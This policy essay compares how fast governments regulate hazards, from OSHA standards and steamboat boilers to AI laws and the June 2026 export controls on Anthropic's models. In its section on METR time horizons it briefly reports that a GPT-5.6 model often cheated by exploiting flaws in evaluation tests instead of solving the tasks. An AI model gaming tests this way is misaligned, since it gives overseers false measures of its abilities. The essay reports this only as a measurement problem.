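The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, issued 58 significant standards from 1981 to 2010. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress, measured how long they took. It counted from OSHA's first public sign that it was working on a standard to the day it published the final rule. The average was seven years and nine months, and about four and a half years of that passed before OSHA published a proposal.

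OSHA's standards took 70 months to develop on average in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. This only partly supports Marchant and colleagues' claim that agencies have slowed in recent decades, since OSHA was faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s. GAO's averages leave out unfinished standards, such as a rule for silica dust that OSHA had been working on since 1997 and still hadn't finalized in 2012. They also leave out the time before OSHA took up a hazard, so the total lag was longer.

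The slowest OSHA standard, on scaffolds at building sites, took 19 years. The quickest took 15 months and set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants. A federal court threw it out in 1992 because OSHA hadn't shown that each substance posed a significant risk at the existing limit. So OSHA had good reason to believe that rushing a standard could waste its work.

The experts and officials whom GAO interviewed mostly blamed three things for the delays:

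- **Procedure.** OSHA has to show that every affected industry can meet a standard and afford it. Its staff usually need the employer's permission to visit a workplace for this research. A survey of an industry takes at least a year to design and get approved, and consulting small businesses through the required panels adds about eight months.
- **Changing priorities.** The official in charge of OSHA typically stays for about three years, less than half the time an average standard takes. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 people on a rule about physical strain at work, instead of the usual five, and other standards had to wait. Congress then cancelled the rule.
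- **Courts.** Judges require stronger evidence from OSHA than from most agencies. Since a Supreme Court decision about benzene in 1980, OSHA has also had to establish a significant risk before it can set a standard.

Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and OSHA finished these in 55 months on average, about half as long as the others took. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, since Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures.

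GAO compared OSHA with two other regulators, though it warned that their laws and resources were too different to serve as models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) works from a congressional list of 187 hazardous air pollutants, with deadlines for controlling them, and doesn't have to prove again that each one is dangerous. The Mine Safety and Health Administration regulates a single industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so its staff already know much of what OSHA has to find out.

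OSHA and the mine regulator differ most in emergencies. Both can issue a temporary standard immediately if workers face grave danger. OSHA did this nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or cancelled at least part of five of them. In 1983 OSHA estimated that six months of a stricter asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but a court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA had not tried again by 2012. The mine regulator issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and nobody challenged them in court.

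OSHA can act faster when it doesn't need a new standard. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and OSHA used this duty to cite Walmart after a crowd of shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008. But OSHA can't easily use it against a hazard that is just emerging, because it has to show that the industry already recognises the hazard. Companies can also act by themselves. After investigators linked diacetyl, a flavouring in microwave popcorn, to severe lung disease in factory workers, manufacturers improved ventilation and reduced or replaced the diacetyl before OSHA had proposed a rule.

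### Why governments rarely plan to revise a rule

A government that can't write rules quickly could at least plan to revise them. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) screened 32 US federal initiatives, mostly in the environment, health and safety, for planned adaptation, which combines reviews of a rule with new evidence. They found five examples.

More than half of the 32 failed because McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that the government had carried them out or that they had changed anything important. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed their rules without collecting evidence about how well the old ones worked. The road safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used a study to change a rule.

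The five programmes that passed covered air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines already on sale, and nutrition for people and for animals. The air pollution programme is the most developed. The EPA sets national limits for six common pollutants, including the ozone limit from Marchant and colleagues' example, and since 1977 the law has required it to review each limit every five years. EPA staff summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit.

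Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on fine particles to answer questions that would matter at the next review. The EPA had begun by limiting the total amount of particles in the air. As scientists learned that smaller particles did more harm, it changed the limit to cover those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Without the reviews, it might have kept reducing visible smoke while missing much of the harm from smaller particles.

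The EPA often missed its five-year deadlines for air pollution reviews, and it began several only after opponents sued. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer interval might be adequate for air pollution, but for AI, even a review that finished on time after five years would come many generations of models too late.

The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident as it happens, rather than on a fixed schedule, and it also studies near misses. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting its advice. The board has made more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

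In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. Where planned adaptation exists, outsiders such as Congress have usually imposed it. Agencies have reason to resist it because reviews use money they need for new rules, and changing a rule can make an agency look weak or inconsistent. Firms may prefer a stable bad rule to a better one that keeps changing, and campaigners may fear that richer opponents will outspend them at every review.

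IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report, gives an example of what happens when regulators don't review their rules. When engineers understood metal casting poorly, regulators required extra metal in cast parts as a safety margin. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. Incumbent firms can be comfortable with such rules because they have already learned to succeed under them.

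A scheduled review can also turn into a political fight. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for cars through 2025 and planned to review them halfway. The Obama administration finished the review early, in January 2017, and kept the targets. The Trump administration reopened it and reached the opposite conclusion in April 2018.

### Why agencies revise most of their rules anyway

Agencies revise rules much more often than McCray and colleagues' result might suggest. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2016) traced the history of 183 rules in four programmes run by OSHA, the EPA and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. The agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once and published 462 revisions in total. The EPA revised nearly 90% of its rules, while OSHA and the FCC revised slightly more than half.

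Many of these revisions were trivial. In one technical correction, OSHA changed "of" to "or" in a table. Another changed only "should" to "shall", but this turned advice about lifting concrete slabs into a legal requirement. Some rules changed much more over time. OSHA made 189 changes to one, over 361 published pages.

The two studies are compatible because they count different things. McCray and colleagues counted programmes that a government had designed to help it learn, while Wagner and colleagues counted every published change. Wagner and colleagues attribute more than 99% of the revisions to agencies informally fixing problems as they notice them, and hardly any to the formal reviews that presidents and Congress have ordered since the 1970s. The figure may be slightly too high, since they also mention that regular reviews required by Congress led to some of the EPA's changes on toxic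 air pollutants. But it fits McCray and colleagues' finding that most of the ordered reviews had little discernible effect.

Informal repair depends on somebody noticing a problem and telling the agency. Regulated companies are good at this because they have lawyers and deal with the rule every day. The EPA usually negotiated changes to its chemical-testing rules with manufacturers by letter, and the public found out later. Only a third of all the revisions went through the formal process in which anyone can comment. The EPA once exempted a whole group of businesses from part of a rule on cleaning solvents without inviting comments first.

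So agencies can adapt rules faster than they can write new ones, which supports the case for starting with a modest rule and adjusting it. But companies will notice an unnecessary burden long before anyone notices that a rule is too weak to prevent a rare disaster. Unless someone other than the companies is looking for weaknesses, a rule that changes in response to complaints will probably become less strict.

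### Five technologies compared

These studies mostly concern agencies that already existed. When a technology is new, a government may have to recognise an unfamiliar danger, pass a law and create a regulator. The table applies the four stages of institutional lag to five American cases.

| | Hazard appears | Recognition | Decision | Commencement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816 | 1824 | 1838 | 1838 | Weak until 1853 |
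| Civil aviation | 1908 | 1925 | 1926 | End of 1926 | 1927 |
| Design of motor cars | 1899 | 1924 | 1966 | 1968 | 1968 |
| Untested new medicines | 1937 | 1937 | 1938 | 1938 | 1938 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | 1974 | 1976 | 1976 | First major penalty in 1981 |

**Steamboats.** Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first fatal boiler explosion came less than a decade later, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour, and Congress considered a bill. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and “The Democracy”*, recounts that the bill failed because Congress was busy with other matters. President Andrew Jackson asked for a law in 1833, but Congress didn't pass one. In April 1838 an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati, and Congress passed the first federal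 safety regulation that summer.

Historians disagree about why this took so long. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a paper by a Harvard law student, attributes the delay to opposition from owners, disputes about what made boilers explode and, above all, doubts about whether Congress had the power to interfere. Mashaw finds little evidence of those doubts, because nobody in either house seems to have objected to the bills on constitutional grounds.

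Ignorance about which boilers were most dangerous was a problem. The 1824 bill called for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, which many people thought were the dangerous kind. But *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) points out that explosions of low-pressure boilers had injured more people up to the early 1830s. A quick ban might have targeted the wrong boilers, as Collingridge would have feared.

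**Aviation.** An aeroplane crash first killed a passenger in 1908, but commercial flying remained small until the 1920s. Industry leaders then asked for federal regulation because they thought aviation would never reach its full potential unless the government made it safer, according to the FAA's account in WTOP's *America 250*. President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation and sent its report to Congress with his support. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act within months, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*. The Act let the government license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, as the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* describes.

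**Motor cars.** The first recorded killing of an American pedestrian by a car was in 1899. States soon set speed limits and began to license drivers, and in 1924 the federal government held a national conference on road safety. But for decades most officials blamed drivers for accidents. Congress didn't authorise national standards for the design of cars until 1966, after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had drawn public attention to the manufacturers.

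**Medicines.** In 1937 an American company dissolved a new drug in a poisonous liquid similar to antifreeze and sold it without testing whether it was safe. The product killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was able to seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none. Less than a year later, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and this part of the law took effect immediately.

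**Recombinant DNA** technology combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, some of the scientists developing it worried that they might create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. Researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The agency began to relax them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

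Asilomar is the only one of the five cases in which people paused the technology while they worked out the rules, so it is the best precedent for pacing frontier AI development. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Most of the scientists affected worked in universities and depended on public money. They risked losing a scientific race, but no company had billions of dollars at stake.

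All these lags depend on the start and end dates chosen. Dangerous medicines were on sale long before 1937, and Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933. If the count starts in 1933, legislators took five years, and the disaster made them finish a bill that was mostly ready. States responded to cars within a few years, so the 67 years from the first pedestrian death to the 1966 law measure only how long the federal government took to regulate car design.

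### What separated fast from slow

| | Steamboats (1838) | Aviation (1926) | Cars (1966) | Medicines (1938) | Recombinant DNA (1976) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Many | Many smaller crashes | Many smaller crashes | Yes | None |
| Few actors | No | Fairly few | Few makers, millions of drivers | No | Yes |
| Agency already in place | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Industry support | Little | Strong | Little | Mixed | Strong, from scientists |
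| Power delegated to an agency | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A visible disaster often makes legislators act, but it doesn't guarantee a quick or good law. Steamboats kept exploding during the 14 years between the first bill to regulate them and the first act. Cars killed far more people, but usually only a few at a time, and the public got used to the deaths. The scientists at Asilomar responded to the risks of recombinant DNA research before it had hurt anyone.

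Having an agency in place seems to matter more. The FDA and the NIH could act within a few years because they already had staff, money and some authority over the people involved. But OSHA also had all three and still took more than seven years, on average, to set a standard.

The burden of proof may explain the difference. OSHA must show that a hazard is serious before restricting it. Under the 1938 law, a drug company had to show that its product was safe, so the FDA didn't need to assemble a case against every new medicine. Aircraft certification works the same way. This supports the proposals for examiners who can block an AI model, but only if developers have to show that the model is safe. An agency that could block a model only by proving imminent danger would be in much the same position as OSHA with asbestos.

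Industry support can shorten the decision from decades to months, as it did in aviation, but the industry may win concessions in return. By 1852 many owners of western steamboats wanted a better inspection law, partly so that the government would pay for the inspections. Langlois and colleagues note that the owners also persuaded Congress to drop a rule that treated any boiler explosion as evidence of their negligence.

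An agency with delegated power can respond without going back to the legislature. Mashaw considers the steamboat law of 1852 remarkably modern because it created a board that could make rules, issue licences and settle disputes, using the best scientific knowledge available. The 1838 law had let local judges appoint the inspectors and had given the inspectors no criteria.

Frontier AI has some of the conditions for fast institutional adaptation. A few companies build the most capable models, and several of their leaders have asked for regulation. But once a company releases a comparable open-weight model, thousands of people can run it, and the situation looks more like cars than like recombinant DNA.

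These five cases can't show which condition matters most, because several conditions usually occur together. Historians also choose such cases knowing how they ended. All five eventually led to a national rule, so the comparison leaves out dangers that governments ignored and technologies that turned out to need no special rule. IRGC's report includes examples where institutions did less well, such as the slow response to research on the harm done by trans fats.

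### Whether the rules made people safer

The date of a law is weak evidence of whether it worked. Steamboats are unusually useful for studying this because Langlois and colleagues estimated, for each year from 1825 to 1860, the number of explosions on the western rivers and how far people travelled.

Steamboats became much safer long before anyone regulated them effectively. Explosions per mile travelled fell by about 80% between the late 1820s and around 1850, as mechanics made better parts and owners began to fit pumps that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was stopped at a dock. This is strong evidence for gradual adaptation. But river traffic grew so fast that total deaths still rose. According to Langlois and colleagues, explosions killed about 30 people in 1825 and 256 in 1850, although the risk per mile had fallen by almost three-quarters.

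The 1838 law had no measurable effect. Inspectors' only income from the job was the $5 that owners paid them per inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector would miss most weaknesses in a boiler if he only looked at it.

Congress tried again in August 1852, after seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Inspectors now had to fill each boiler with water every year and test it at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also order repairs and license engineers. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*.

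Langlois and colleagues used the trend before the law to project how many explosions would have happened without it. From 1853 to 1860, the actual rate averaged about 63% below the projection. This is evidence for independent inspectors, but it covers only eight years after the law, and better gauges and pumps were spreading at about the same time. *Not Originally Intended*, in the Claremont Review of Books, also questions Mashaw's view that the inspectors almost certainly saved lives.

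Langlois and colleagues suspect that government research did more for safety than regulation did. In 1830 the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study why steamboat boilers exploded, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. The institute's engineers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew about it. More than a decade later, in 1849, the patent commissioner published long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

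Cars show a similar mixture of gradual improvement and regulation. Deaths per mile driven fell by about two-thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957, without any federal design standards, but by only 8% over the next ten years. In the two decades after 1967, when the new standards were coming into force, they fell by 52%. Better roads and medical care probably contributed to that decline, so we can't tell from these figures how much of it was due to the law.

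## How fast governments have responded to AI

Governments have responded to AI faster than the US Congress responded to steamboats or cars. Congress passed its first steamboat law 14 years after its first steamboat bill, while the European Union took about three years to pass its AI Act, and California took less than two to pass a law on frontier models. But AI changes much faster than steamboats did, and some of the duties in these laws don't yet apply to anyone.

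The table starts with recognition of a hazard, dated from the first formal draft, bill or public plan, because nobody knows exactly when most AI hazards first appeared. The last column gives the earliest date on which an authority could impose penalties, though enforcement may come much later.

| Response | Recognition | Decision | Commencement | Enforcement possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Anthropic's models | June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 (ended 30 June) |
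| US voluntary testing before release | By May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | Framework due by 1 August 2026 | Never, because it is voluntary |
| China's rules for generative AI services | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | November 2023 | Never, because it has no power to compel |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
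| California's SB 53 | February 2024, with SB 1047 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | December 2022 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK bill on frontier AI | July 2024 | None yet | None yet | None yet |

Governments made executive decisions and set up new technical bodies within weeks or months. The statutes took almost two years or longer to become enforceable, and the EU's high-risk duties will have taken more than six and a half. Enforcement usually came last, but the export controls were an exception because the Commerce Department already had the legal power and only had to send a letter.

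### Europe's law in stages

The European Commission proposed the AI Act a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use, so software that screens job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would face hardly any. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. The governments of the member states added general-purpose AI to their negotiating position in December 2022, and the final Act has a whole chapter on these models. The long negotiation did some good, because if the EU had passed the original draft within a year, it would have had to reopen the Act almost immediately.

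According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act was signed on 13 June 2024, about three years and two months after the proposal. OSHA took about as long, on average, to turn a proposed workplace standard into a final rule, so the EU wasn't unusually slow for ordinary regulation.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Its first bans applied from February 2025, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission could fine these developers only from 2 August 2026, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out, so for a year it couldn't fine them for breaking those duties.

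The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI have been delayed the most. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and a year later for AI that serves as a safety component in products with their own safety laws. The Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The member states gave their final approval on 29 June 2026, and the EU published the text on 24 July, at the very last minute according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

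The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the two starting dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities that would supervise companies were both late. Starting on time would therefore have cost companies much more than lawmakers had expected.

The EU passed these amendments to the AI Act in 250 days, nearly five times as fast as the original Act, which took almost 1,200 days from proposal to entry into force. Many companies wanted the amendments, which may have helped them pass quickly.

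### California, New York and the order against state laws

California took two attempts to pass a law on frontier AI safety. Legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly one year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law based on disclosure, which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature, but almost 20 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. The longer figure is the better measure of lag, because both bills addressed the same hazard and the second built on the first.

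New York passed its RAISE Act more quickly, partly because legislators could learn from California. But the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. In Illinois, developers won't need independent audits until 2028.

The federal government also moved quickly, but against regulation. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws. *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Trump wanted AI companies to have a central source of approval. Lawfare explains that the order relies on federal agencies and on conditions attached to federal funding, including broadband money. The order cannot repeal state laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

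New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and California's law took effect three weeks after the order. An executive order is quick to sign but weak against a statute. The order may have more effect on legislatures that haven't acted yet, since they now risk losing federal money.

### A British institute and Chinese ministries

The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million of initial funding. That November it turned the taskforce into what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). By May 2024 the institute had published results from its tests of five leading models. Ministers could do this without new legislation because the institute needed only money, staff and the cooperation of developers.

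Britain took about six months to set up AISI, which can study the risk and so shortens the recognition stage. Officials can use its estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, for example, to judge roughly how long they have to prepare. But AISI can't make a developer hand over a model or fix a flaw. In July 2024 a new government said it would legislate on the most powerful models, and by early December 2026 it still hadn't introduced a bill or given anyone power over the risk.

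China made binding rules faster than any Western legislature. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI services. The regulator and six other government bodies issued the final version in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. By the end of the month, regulators had cleared several companies to open their chatbots to the public.

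Chinese regulators had a head start because they had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic images and video. They had also set up a registry of algorithms, which they could extend to chatbots. This fits the historical cases, in which existing agencies tended to act sooner. The regulators also revised their draft quickly. The draft would have required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, which nobody could do for text collected from the internet. The final rules instead require companies to take effective measures to improve the data.

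China's speed is only a limited model for other countries. Chinese ministries don't have to win over an elected legislature or defend their rules before independent courts, and the people affected have little power to object. The 2023 rules were also largely about what chatbots may say, including about politics, so they are weak evidence that China would respond as quickly to a model that could help make a biological weapon.

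### Eighteen days in June 2026

The fastest US response came in June 2026. The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on its first day in office and had generally resisted new rules. According to Mondaq (2026), it changed course because of new frontier models with consequences for cybersecurity. Executives from several companies had planned to attend the signing of a new order on 21 May, but Trump postponed it, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He later signed the order without a ceremony, PBS reported.

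President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. It also told the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Three days after the order, the administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

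The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it, under export control law, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone.

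Insurance Journal (2026) called the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's models the most significant intervention US officials had ever made in an AI company's operations. The department later let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

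The government can stop a frontier model within hours, which answers the common worry that a dangerous model would stay in use while Congress debates. But doing so took an unusual reading of a law written for other purposes, and lawyers disagreed about whether that reading was sound. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since a customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer while the model stays on the company's servers. The essay also pointed out that the export rules make an exception for software that is already widely available.

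The episode was also a poor example of proportionate regulation, because a lighter measure might have been enough. If the department could later allow access for trusted partners, perhaps it could have started by doing so. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States has no trusted, standard way to evaluate the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Officials in a hurry therefore resort to emergency controls or private pressure.

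### What speed costs

The June letter resembles "presidential regulation", in which a president uses his own powers to regulate the economy in ways Congress didn't explicitly plan. Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) explain in *Presidential Regulation* why it is so fast. The president doesn't have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments. He can also cut short the usual consultation between agencies. Courts review his decisions less strictly than an agency's, especially when he cites national security or foreign affairs.

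Because the June letter came from the Commerce Department, it isn't a pure example of what they describe, but it had the weaknesses they criticise:

- **Transparency.** The government didn't publish the letter. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description of it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time.
- **Accountability.** Customers and foreign governments had no chance to comment. When presidents regulate in this way, they choose which experts and interest groups to consult, as Jotwell points out in a review of the article.
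- **Stability.** In four weeks, federal policy on Anthropic's newest models went from voluntary cooperation to a compulsory licence and back.

Biden's AI policy was unstable because it relied on an executive order. The order, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to report on their most powerful models. It was quick to write, but Trump could revoke it just as quickly, and he did so less than 15 months later. A statute would have taken longer to pass, but Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it.

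Abrupt action can also do damage abroad. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* compares the embargo with American surveillance. The White House added safeguards for foreigners in 2014, but distrust remained, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. A foreign hospital or bank that lost access to its AI model overnight in June has a similar reason to look for a supplier that Washington can't switch off. If it chose an open Chinese model, American officials would have less influence over the model's safety.

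The case for acting fast is still strong when the danger is real and close, because no statute could have passed in time. But the government has never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the 18 days prevented anything.

Meyer and Sitaraman say presidents increasingly regulate alone partly because Congress is gridlocked and partly because the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to defend ambitious rules. If Meyer and Sitaraman are right, every year without a federal AI law makes another improvised presidential order more likely.

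### How far AI moved in the meantime

Lags are easier to compare if they are converted into AI progress. METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. If this horizon doubles at a steady rate, then:

number of doublings = lag ÷ doubling time

During a lag of n doublings, AI's horizon, the length of tasks it can handle, grows by a factor of 2^n. After a lag of three doublings, for example, AI can handle tasks eight times as long by the time the response arrives.

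METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that AI time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. According to Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, a later METR data file gives about 129 days.

In California, 694 days passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the date SB 53 took effect. With a doubling time of 131 days, that is 5.3 doublings, or 39-fold growth. METR's longer trend, from 2019 to 2025, is more suitable for the EU's original lawmaking because much of that work happened before progress sped up. That trend has a doubling time of 196 days, so the 1,198 days from the Commission's proposal to the AI Act's entry into force come to 6.1 doublings, or about 69-fold growth.

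The table uses 131 days for periods since 2023.

| Period | Days | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Anthropic's models | 18 | 0.1 | 1.1-fold |
| China's generative AI rules, from draft to commencement | 126 | 1.0 | 1.9-fold |
| UK taskforce's announcement to the institute's launch | 192 | 1.5 | 2.8-fold |
| EU postponement of the first high-risk duties | 487 | 3.7 | 13-fold |
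| California, from SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's start | 694 | 5.3 | 39-fold |

By this measure, the EU's postponement alone costs more AI progress than China's whole rule-making process and the founding of the British institute together.

These results are very sensitive to the doubling time. METR also calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, California's lag equals 7.8 doublings, or about 220-fold growth. With a doubling time of 196 days, the growth is only 12-fold.

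Comparing individual models gives a rough check on growth. METR estimates that a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes and that Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, had one of 320 minutes, an 89-fold increase. But METR's previous set of tasks gave 8.5 and 289 minutes for the same unchanged models, only a 34-fold increase.

The newest models are even harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that long. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement. So nobody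 knows whether the 131-day trend still holds, and evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up suggests the trend may now be too slow.

Even a perfect measurement of the length of tasks AI can finish would be a poor guide to danger. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. AI does worse on messier work. A model that can finish tasks 39 times as long isn't 39 times as likely to cause a disaster, and one more doubling could matter more than the previous five if it made a new kind of attack possible.

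Rules also go out of date at different rates. A law that relies on developers' own frameworks can stay current through many doublings, while one that lists particular tests might be outdated after one. The number of doublings therefore shows how much could have changed while lawmakers worked, but not whether the change mattered to the rule.

### Whether amendment and delay count as adaptation

A government that changes its AI law might be learning or might be failing to carry out its plans. The EU's 2026 amendments fit either explanation.

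On the favourable reading, the EU did what an adaptive regulator should do. It introduced the AI Act in stages, learned from the early ones that companies and authorities weren't ready, and changed the timetable before the problem became serious. It didn't repeal any duty that already applied. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendments for a broad pause.

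The EU also narrowed the Act's definition of a "safety component", which had risked treating software as high-risk when it merely made a product more convenient or efficient. It then widened the Act's scope by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and those that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They can also apply to a general image generator if people can predictably use it to make such images and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Apps of this kind had spread since the Act's adoption, and the EU banned them less than two and a half years after signing the Act.

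On the unfavourable reading, the EU missed its own deadlines and moved them. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because the standards and the authorities were late, not because they had discovered that AI in hiring or policing was safer than they thought. Both the standards and the authorities were Europe's own responsibility. Planned adaptation also requires new evidence about the rule itself, and late preparations don't show whether the rule works.

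The postponement also has lasting effects, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A program for ranking job applicants that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale in the same version indefinitely without meeting the new requirements. Under the old timetable, it would have had to meet them from the start. Most AI products change often, so many will lose this exemption, but companies now have a reason to describe their changes as minor. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 at the latest.

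Extending the deadline also hurts the EU's credibility. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors saved. The next time the EU sets a deadline, more companies may wait and lobby for another extension.

The new bans and the narrower definition are good examples of adaptation, because lawmakers responded to something they had learned about the technology or the law. The postponement resulted mostly from a failure to prepare. It may still have been the best choice left by 2026, since duties that nobody knows how to meet or check would have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. Whether the extra 16 months help depends on the standards bodies and national authorities that were late the first time. The European Union has told the Commission to have guidance and other support ready in time, but the new dates will apply even if the standards aren't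 ready.

The American reversals are harder to classify. California's veto led to an expert report and a law that legislators could pass, but it also caused a 15-month delay and the loss of several of the stronger provisions. New York amended its law before it took effect, mainly to match California's. This made compliance simpler but couldn't have reflected any experience of how the law worked. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, it may have learned that the models were safe enough, that the controls were unworkable, or only that the controls were unpopular. It published no explanation that would help future officials make better decisions.

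## Whether developers' safety work holds under commercial pressure

Rules that leave the detailed safety work to AI developers depend on the developers continuing that work when it becomes expensive. Light rules like California's may be enough if they do, but otherwise a law that makes a company follow its own safety framework requires only what the company is still willing to put in it.

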